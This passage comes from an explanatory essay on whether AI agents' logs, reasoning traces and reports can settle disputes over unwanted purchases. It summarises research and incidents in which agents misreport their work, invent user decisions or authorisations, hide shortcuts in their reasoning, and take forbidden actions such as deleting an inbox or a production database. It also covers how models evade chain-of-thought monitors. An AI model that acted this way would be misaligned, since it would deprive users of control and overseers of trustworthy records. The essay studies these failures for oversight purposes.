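Arbel and Hoffman's main reply is an experiment with a known right answer. They took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then chose among four possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and lawyers about 59%, while six recent models averaged 88%. The models did about as well on 119 further contracts.

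This is good evidence that current models can recover what the parties to a contract wrote, but much of the success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. The models were right 68% of the time even without seeing the contract. When the hidden clause departed from the usual legal or market terms, they were right about 60% of the time. Lawyers had the same weakness. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* reports that, in a dispute over surplus bottles, lawyers scored 37.5% and the public scored 61.6%, because many lawyers assumed the industry's normal arrangement.

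A user who disputes an agent's purchase may well have wanted something unusual, and a short chat contains far fewer clues than a commercial contract. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, and all six got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong. If a provider has a second model interpret the user's message and its interpretation matches the agent's, both may have misread the message in the same way.

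Arbel and Hoffman want judges, not models, to decide cases. Each side would disclose the model, version, settings and exact question it used, so that the other side can run its own test and the judge can weigh both. They also suggest that when agents write the contracts, the user's instructions could become "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside a written contract about what it was supposed to say.

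### One instruction in detail

Suppose a user and an agent have been comparing three hotels in Lisbon, and the user types "OK, finalize the hotel." The agent books the cheapest one at a non-refundable rate. The user complains that they only wanted to choose a hotel. The instruction has at least three plausible readings, and an earlier message could support any of them.

| What "finalize the hotel" could mean | An earlier message that would support it |
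|---|---|
| Choose one of the three and report back | "Once we've picked one I'll book it myself" |
| Fill in the booking and stop before payment | "Let me see the total before you charge my card" |
| Book the room and pay | "Use my saved card, I need a confirmation tonight" |

Past conversations could help too. If the user typed "finalize the flights" last month and thanked the agent for buying them, the third reading becomes more likely. This evidence is weaker if the user had approved that payment separately.

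Later messages need more care. If the user asked "Has the confirmation come through?" before they had any reason to complain, that would be strong evidence that they expected a booking. A message sent after they saw the charge is weaker evidence, because by then they had a reason to prefer one reading of their request. The answer to a clarifying question would have been more conclusive, but only on the point the question raised. If the agent had asked "Shall I pay now?" and the user had said yes, that would show they agreed to pay, but not whether they accepted the non-refundable rate.

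Without any of these messages, the sentence fits all three readings. A language model could estimate which one is most common, but this user might not use the word as most people do. The user may also never have thought about cancelling, in which case they had no preference about the rate, and an adjudicator would have to decide who should bear the cost of that omission. The agent had good reason to ask first because the payment was hard to reverse, but that isn't evidence of what the user meant by "finalize".

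## Does a reasoning trace show how the agent understood the request?

When a user's instruction has several possible readings, the agent has to act on one, and the reasoning trace is the part of the log most likely to show which. If the trace for the Lisbon booking includes "they said finalize, so I should book and pay", the provider could offer it as evidence that the agent took "finalize" as an order to pay. The trace would be much weaker evidence of what the user wanted, which the user's own messages show more directly.

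A reasoning trace is evidence of how the agent understood the request only to the extent that the trace is faithful. A model may write down one reason for an action that had another cause. Nobody can yet read a model's whole decision process from its internal workings, so researchers mostly test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the model's answer and checking whether the trace accounts for the difference.

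### The hint test

The most common test uses multiple-choice questions and a planted hint. Suppose a model answers C. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researchers count the second trace as faithful if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and as unfaithful if it argues for B on scientific grounds and never mentions the professor. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. It excludes answers that didn't switch, since the hint may have had no effect on them.

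An engineer could test the shirt agent in the same way, by running the task many times with a banner reading "only 2 left" on the shop's page and many times without it. If the agent bought the shirt mostly when the banner was there, but its traces contained only "the user needs a shirt", the traces would leave out part of the cause.

The test covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so a trace can pass it and still be wrong about everything else. It also checks whether the trace reports what influenced the agent, which is slightly different from whether it shows how the agent understood the request. For example, the shirt agent's trace might correctly restate the ban on buying but omit the reason the agent bought anyway. That trace would be good evidence of how the agent read the request, but not of why it acted.

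### What the tests have found

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models' written reasoning mentions the cues that influence their answers. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. On 13 hard reasoning tasks, cues like this lowered two models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

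In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning trace short, reworded it or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The results depended heavily on the task. Letting the model reason changed its answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of easier questions.

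Both studies used models that wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, careful explanation doesn't show that a trace is complete.

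Those two models are now old and make a small sample. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

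The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of those that reported someone's opinion. The low figure for consistency is a concern because an AI agent often works with its own earlier notes. If a stored note about "fast delivery" led the agent to order at once, the note might well not appear in the trace. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

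These percentages are imprecise because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the thinking text with the final answer the user would see. It covers 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. A program searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

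| | Hint words in the final answer | No hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the thinking text** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint words in the thinking text** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. This share varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had hint words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B had them only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases.

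The word search probably overstates how candid the thinking text is. A trace may contain "professor" just because the model restated the question before working on it. Some of the wrong answers may also be mistakes the model would have made without the hint. Still, the gap favors the thinking text so strongly that an investigator who has both texts should prefer it as evidence of what influenced the agent. A log that keeps only the agent's report to the user would lose much of that evidence, whether or not the report is truthful about what the user had permitted.

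Hint tests plant an influence and then look for it, so they don't measure how often ordinary traces are misleading. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" produced the answers. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on.

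These two models did far worse on tests with planted hints. That is compatible with their better results on pairs of opposite questions, which reveal only one kind of unfaithfulness. A disputed purchase probably falls between the two tests, because nobody plants a hint in an ordinary shopping task, but shop pages are full of text meant to influence readers.

### When the model needs its reasoning

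Some researchers think that hint tests make traces look worse than they are. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace becomes part of how it reaches the answer. Using a planted hint doesn't require intermediate results, so the model can read "the professor thinks B" and answer B without writing anything about the hint.

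Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) developed this argument at Google DeepMind in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave models harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, and had a second model, the monitor, check the traces for signs of the harmful goal. The models could hide the goal only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

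METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Von Arx et al., 2025). Its researchers repeated the hint test with hints that the model had to decode first, and the decoding nearly always appeared in the trace. They also argued that a reader can learn a great deal from a trace even if it doesn't mention that the model used the hint, because other details may reveal the hint's influence.

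A trace can therefore be useful for oversight even if it doesn't fully explain the model's decision. Researchers call the broader property monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a model in OpenAI's 2025 research that cheated by ending software tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

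In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu measured how the role of the reasoning trace changes with task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to something false, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the false step hadn't determined the result, but if it followed the false step to a wrong answer, the answer depended on the written reasoning.

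Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the planted error in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. On the maths problems, it usually continued as if the false step weren't there. The three results are not quite comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in the maths problems and sentences in the other two sets. When they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time, so difficulty seems to explain most of the difference.

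All three models in the study are small by current standards, and the one trained specifically to reason followed fewer planted errors. The experiment tests only whether the written steps affect what the model writes next, not whether they accurately describe what happened inside the model. The results do support the main point of Emmons and colleagues, that a trace is more closely tied to the answer when the task is hard for the model.

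### Which kind of case is a disputed instruction?

Interpreting a simple instruction is closer to the easy end of this range. A model doesn't need several written steps to work out that "do not buy it" forbids a purchase, or to decide that "finalize" means "pay". It could settle on a reading at once and then write a justification. A sentence such as "the user clearly wants me to complete the order" may therefore have had no effect on what the agent did.

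Other parts of the same trace may be more reliable. Suppose the user set a limit of $30, but the shirt agent's trace contains the calculation "$28 plus $9 shipping is $37, which is under the $40 limit." If the agent used this result to choose between shirts, the wrong limit was part of its reasoning, and the trace is strong evidence that it misread or misremembered the number. Investigators will learn more from steps where the agent had to use its interpretation of the request than from steps where it only stated that interpretation. The calculation still can't show what the user wanted, though it can lead investigators to the message in which the user typed "$30".

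A trace can also show that the model had certain information. If the shirt agent's trace includes "the user told me not to buy", the model almost certainly still had those words, or a note of them, when it wrote the sentence. The agent is therefore probably not the first of the three, which had lost the instruction. This inference holds even if the trace misreports the model's motives. But a trace that never mentions the ban is compatible with all three agents. To find out whether the instruction was missing, an engineer can check the text that the harness sent to the model at that step, if the log includes it.

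The opposing argument is stronger for long tasks. An agent that compares forty flights, keeps a running total and drops options as it goes probably has to write much of this down. If the user complains that the agent ignored a preference for morning departures, the trace may show at which step the agent stopped applying it. But the agent might never have needed to write out its first interpretation of the request.

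### Why a good average doesn't certify one trace

Even if a provider proved that its model's traces are faithful 90% of the time, the trace in dispute could still be among the other 10%.

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read more than 1,000 traces from four models and labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an argument that seemed to start from its conclusion. They also recorded whether the final answer was right.

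| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 605 | 185 |
| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the right answers and about 52% of the wrong ones came with an unfaithful trace, so even a right answer doesn't guarantee a faithful trace. The difference matters because users complain mostly when something seems to have gone wrong. If agents' traces follow the same pattern, a provider's average across all traces would overstate how reliable the disputed ones are.

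For the 189 wrong answers with faithful traces, the experts thought the trace accurately showed the agent's mistaken reasoning. Similarly, a trace in a dispute might accurately record how the agent came to believe that the user wanted a non-refundable room. It would be excellent evidence of how the agent understood the request, even though the user didn't want that kind of room.

The experts' labels also have limits. After discussing difficult cases, they agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But they could see only the text, not what had happened inside the model. A smooth and complete trace written after the model had settled on its answer could have fooled both of them.

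Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic methods for finding the unfaithful traces. They used the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if a method finds every unfaithful trace and raises no false alarms. The best methods used another language model as a judge, but even these were unreliable on traces from stronger models. On one set of factual questions, a judge that assessed whole traces scored 76.1 on those from Qwen2.5-7B, but only 52.6 on those from GPT-4o-mini and 50.9 on those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A score near 50 could mean that the judge missed half of the unfaithful traces and that half of its alarms were false. Current models, including those available as judges, are much stronger than the ones tested, so the exact scores may no longer hold.

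A single trace is hard to assess because the usual signs of unfaithfulness appear only when researchers compare several runs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position* about models that adjust their answers to please the user. Each answer may look coherent by itself, and the problem appears only when someone checks how the answers change with the user's stated opinion. The hint test also needs at least two runs, but the log of a disputed purchase contains only one.

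An investigator could test the trace's explanation by rerunning the agent. In the hotel case, they could replace "finalize" with "choose", change nothing else, and run both versions a hundred times. If the agent paid for the room about equally often in each, the word "finalize" probably had little effect, even if the agent gave it as the reason in the original trace. If the agent paid only when the message contained "finalize", the trace's explanation would be much more plausible. The investigator would need the same version of the model and the same web pages. The results would show how the agent tends to behave, but they wouldn't prove what happened in the original run or show what the user meant by "finalize".

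### What a reasoning summary leaves out

Everything so far assumes that somebody has the full trace, but developers who build on Claude or on OpenAI's models usually don't receive it, as the first section explained. Google takes a similar approach. According to its developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, each step of a Gemini model's reasoning comes with an encrypted "signature" that represents the model's internal reasoning state, while a readable summary is optional. A log can therefore contain every reasoning step but no text that a judge could read.

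A summary of a reasoning trace loses the original wording. Suppose the hotel agent's raw trace contained "Finalize might just mean pick one. But the cheap rate ends tonight, so I'll book it." A summary might be "Booking the cheapest hotel as requested." That would be reasonable for someone following the agent's progress, but in a dispute it would leave out the two most important facts, that the agent noticed the ambiguity and that it booked because of the deadline. It would also add "as requested", which a reader could mistake for evidence that the user had asked for a booking.

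The gap Young found between thinking texts and final answers shows how much can be lost when a model writes a shorter text for users. It doesn't measure how much reasoning summaries leave out, which could be more or less because the summaries often come from a different model with different instructions.

A summary also makes it harder to explain an omission. If it doesn't mention the instruction not to buy, the agent may have lost the instruction, kept it but not written about it, or written about it in a passage the summary left out. An investigator with the raw trace could rule out the last of these. But if the trace itself is unfaithful, even an accurate summary of it is misleading about the cause of the agent's behavior.

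### Do traces stay informative once people rely on them?

The tests above describe traces as they were when researchers examined them. Training can change what a model writes about its actions without changing the actions to match, and this risk grows once someone has a reason to care what the traces contain.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

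Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google didn't use the first run for any released model, and gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

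OpenAI had seen much the same thing in 2025. Naru News reports that when researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less often but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer showed the cheating.

Disputes over purchases could put similar pressure on reasoning traces. A provider that keeps losing claims because of sentences like "the user said no, but stock is low" has a motive to train its model to stop writing them. The traces could also change without any bad intent, for example if a provider rewarded its agent for seeming attentive to instructions and the grader read the reasoning as well as the result. The traces would then contain more sentences like "the user wants me to complete this order", but the agent might be no better at following instructions. The log would look more favourable to the provider, and an adjudicator couldn't tell from the log alone what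 had changed.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described reasoning traces as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems, and warned that this method might be fragile. They asked developers of leading models to consider how their decisions would affect the use of traces for oversight.

By late 2026 there were signs that traces were becoming less informative for other reasons too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

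One of these properties is how much a model needs to write. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down its working. For the models the institute had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. This weakens the argument that models must show their reasoning on hard tasks, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require written reasoning. Deciding whether a message permits a purchase probably never required it.

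Models also have some control over what they write in their reasoning. When the institute told models to leave out particular content, recent models did so better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in normal use. A shopping agent usually has no instruction to hide why it bought a shirt, so these tests are weak evidence of what a typical trace omits.

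OpenAI became less optimistic during 2026 about monitoring models through their reasoning traces. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects this control and how much models can do without written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, and so can training on text that other models produced. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor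 through their traces. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers outside OpenAI had already complained that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

The trend from older to newer models isn't smooth. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. A provider may therefore be unable to say how trustworthy its agent's traces were on the day of a disputed purchase unless it has kept that version of the model to test. Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025 would be a poor substitute, as would results from maths problems if the dispute is about a hotel booking.

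## Do agents report truthfully what they were told and allowed to do?

Most users read an agent's report but never its reasoning trace. In the report, the agent often states what it was told or allowed to do, such as "I booked the room as you asked" or "I couldn't go ahead without approval". An investigator can check these statements against the user's messages, the approvals on file and the agent's tool calls. Statements about why the agent acted are much harder to check.

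*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) made this comparison for simulated office tasks. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a particular action. The tools were simulated and usually let forbidden actions go through. A language model checked each final report against a log kept by the test environment. The researchers called a violation "informed" if the agent had seen the deciding fact before it acted.

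### Asking for permission too late

In one run, an agent had to bring a company's monthly cloud bill below $5,000. It found a group of servers that cost $3,400 a month, and a notice that another team had reserved them and nobody was allowed to stop them. It stopped them anyway. It then noted in its reasoning that it had broken the policy and should now ask for permission. It worded the request as if the servers were still running, and the owner refused. The agent's final report told the user about the refusal and concluded that the bill couldn't come down far enough. The report was accurate about the refusal, but a reader would think the servers were still running.

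The researchers collected 1,081 informed violations by three models. When the agent asked for permission after acting, 70% of the reports were false, compared with 8% when it didn't, but the models behaved very differently. The table also includes a fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers had decided in advance to report separately. Its figures are imprecise because it produced only 39 informed violations.

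| Model | Runs with a violation after the agent saw the deciding fact | Informed violations followed by a late request | False reports after an informed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3% | 43% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2% | 18% | 46% |

Muse made late requests far more often than Gemma-4 and gpt-oss did, and about 70% of its reports were false whether or not it had made one. Pooling the models therefore exaggerates how much more common false reports are after a late request. Among runs of the same model on the same type of task, they were 2.8 times as common after a late request as without one.

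A late request is therefore a useful warning sign, but the absence of one shouldn't reassure an investigator much. Only about 8% of the 1,081 violations had a late request, so by a rough calculation more than half of the false reports came from runs without one.

A report can also mislead when the approvals it cites are real. In another run, Gemma-4 stopped two groups of servers, one of which served customers, and got approval for both afterwards. Its report listed the approvals, with ticket numbers, before the actions. Someone who looked up the tickets would find them, and only the order of events in the log would show that the approvals came after the servers were stopped.

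Missing information doesn't explain most of these false reports. When agents received an accurate list of their own actions just before writing their reports, the share that were false after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. All four models are small and open-weight, and the tests involved no real user or company. The judge was Qwen3.8, one of the models under test. A separate language model, without access to the judge's labels, agreed with about nine in ten of its findings that a report was false. But in one sample, 9 of the 19 reports that the judge had passed as candid contained a false statement. Correcting for such errors changed the overall contrast to 79% against 9%.

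### False reasons given beforehand

Fayyazi and colleagues also studied published transcripts from a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline. The agents, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, made 894 changes to bookings, of which 227 broke the airline's policy. In 26% of these violations, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. The share ranged from 21% for o4-mini to 33% for GPT-4.1, and the researchers estimate that it would be about 40% overall if their judge had caught every case. They found no such statement before any of the 667 allowed changes.

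In one transcript, a customer wanted a refund on 15 May for a flight booked on 12 May. The policy allowed a refund within 24 hours of booking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave both dates correctly but told the customer that the booking fell within the last 24 hours, and cancelled it with a full refund.

The researchers call this fabricating the authorisation, but an honest mistake would look the same. An agent that miscounts the days will make a forbidden change and give the customer a false reason for it. The zero for allowed changes isn't surprising, because an agent that makes an allowed change has a true reason to give.

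Another of the researchers' tests fits the explanation that the agent was mistaken, at least for open-weight models. They gave gpt-oss transcripts that stopped just before 99 forbidden changes, and it went ahead with 40% of them. When they added a truthful answer that the change was not allowed, it went ahead with none. Whatever the cause, a statement that "your booking qualifies" shows only what the agent told the customer, and checking whether it was true requires the booking record.

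### Decisions the user never made

An agent may also misreport the user's choices. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research group Transluce published in August 2026, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection, and some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

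In one session, the agent's job was to interview the user about a planned feature and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had selected a specific option. It then saved the invented decisions and summarized them. The user, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted making them up.

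In this session, the reasoning trace, the saved file and the agent's report all gave the same false account. The same model had written all three, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the account was true. Only the empty tool outputs showed that the user hadn't answered. In the servers case, by contrast, the agent admitted in its trace what it concealed in its report. An investigator can't assume that the trace will show when a report is false.

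### What a short report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work its report covers. The study matched each claim in the final reports from 5,115 real coding sessions to an action in the log. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

Reports leave out most actions largely because they are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so even an excellent report with four claims could cover only about 7% of 59 actions. A user who asked for a hotel booking wouldn't want a list of every page the agent opened. The measure also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one, so it can't show whether agents tend to leave out the actions that users would object to. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less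 complete when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

More relevant to disputes, they also compared the sequence of steps in each report with the agent's stated plan and with what it did. Reports tended to match the agent's actions when it had followed its plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. For example, if a hotel agent says it will compare rooms, show the total and then book, but never shows the total, its report might still describe all three steps. The comparison is coarse, because a report with four claims has little sequence to compare.

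Some reports also included claims that the log didn't support. One said "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check them was too lenient. It accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. A provider that relies on a model to verify its agents' reports could have the same problem.

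### Instructions that stay in the log but leave the model's view

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 coding sessions in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%, with some episodes in more than one category. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong, and they leave out any false report that the developer believed.

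An agent can break an explicit instruction because the instruction is no longer in the text its model sees. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task gets close to that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the conversation, and the agent continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Compaction*, a page in the OpenClaw agent's documentation, the full conversation stays on disk and only the text the model sees on its next turn changes. UK AISI describes the same arrangement in its Inspect testing software. The log can therefore contain the user's instruction word for word while the agent works from a summary that omits it.

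This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in February that Yue's OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. In Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on.

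Yue wasn't sure of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

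The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75, so losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Repeating it may not have been enough to undo other changes in the summary. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails.

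Estimates of how often instructions disappear vary widely. Across the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept 17% of the instructions that the researchers had inserted, mostly into long conversations made by joining separate ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81%. Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch, a category that would include "Do not buy it." Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition.

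Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary draws on the one before. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. However, agents in these tests had begun to cheat before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes instructions that compaction deletes from those that remain in a long text but have less influence on the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which notes stored in an agent's memory also lost the limits on their use, in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

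Even if an instruction is later lost, the stored message still proves what the user said. But a provider that shows the ban on buying near the top of the log hasn't shown that the text that the harness sent to the model at the checkout included the ban. OpenClaw saves each summary in the session transcript, according to its documentation, so an investigator could find the one in which the instruction disappeared.

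### What an apology can prove

Agents often apologise when users confront them, and the apology can look like a confession. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment", admitted ignoring instructions and said that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered.

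Other evidence supports only some of these statements. Dhaka Stream reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion but said that backups allowed a one-click restore. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back database changes. So the agent was right that it had deleted the database and apparently wrong that the loss was permanent. Nobody can check whether it "panicked", and the word may just be something people say in apologies.

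How a user asks for an explanation also affects its value as evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin as asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already included the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so an agent could agree with all three without checking any of them. Yue's agent also admitted breaking her instructions and apologised, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent may have learned of it again only from her complaint.

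Fayyazi and colleagues found that an agent's account can depend heavily on how it is requested. In one test, they asked agents for a report using either a neutrally worded request or a form with separate fields for actions, evidence and limitations. With the form, false reports by Muse fell from 80% to 31%, but those by gpt-oss rose from 16% to 42%. In one run, gpt-oss had used a colleague's personal access token. It left this out of its neutral report, and the form's limitations field led it to write that no step had violated policy.

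The researchers also had a model write several reports from exactly the same point in a run. In 87 runs, it produced at least one honest report and at least one false one. The researchers selected these runs because the reports differed, so the count can't be used to estimate how common this is. Still, an investigator who asks once and gets a candid answer might have received a false one on another try.

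An apology is good evidence of what the agent told the user at that moment. This can matter because a user who believes an apology that says deleted data can't be recovered may not try to restore it, and could blame the provider for the delay. An apology can also point to facts that the user didn't know, such as which command deleted the files, and an investigator can then look for that command in the log. The agent that invented its user's decisions confessed accurately, but the 16 empty answers are the proof that it invented them.

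Suppose the shirt agent writes, "You told me not to buy it, but I ordered it because stock was low." The user's message can confirm the first part, and the retailer can confirm the order. The explanation about stock would need a record from before the complaint, such as a shop page with a low-stock warning that the agent read before ordering. Even that would show only that the agent saw the warning, not that it ordered because of it.

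## Would a court admit the log as evidence?

Suppose the shirt buyer sues the agent's provider, and each side wants to use part of the log. In an American federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence would determine which parts the judge or jury may consider, and most states have similar rules. A dispute over one shirt would more likely go to a small-claims court or an arbitrator, and these usually don't have to follow the rules strictly. Large claims and class actions could reach a court that must follow them.

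A judge would probably admit most of the log. The rules require little proof that a record is genuine, and American courts generally don't treat a computer's own output as hearsay. But a judge may admit an entry for one purpose and not for another, so the court would have to consider each layer of the log separately.

### Showing that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901, the party offering a record has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. An engineer could testify that they exported the log from the provider's storage, and point to its account number and timestamps.

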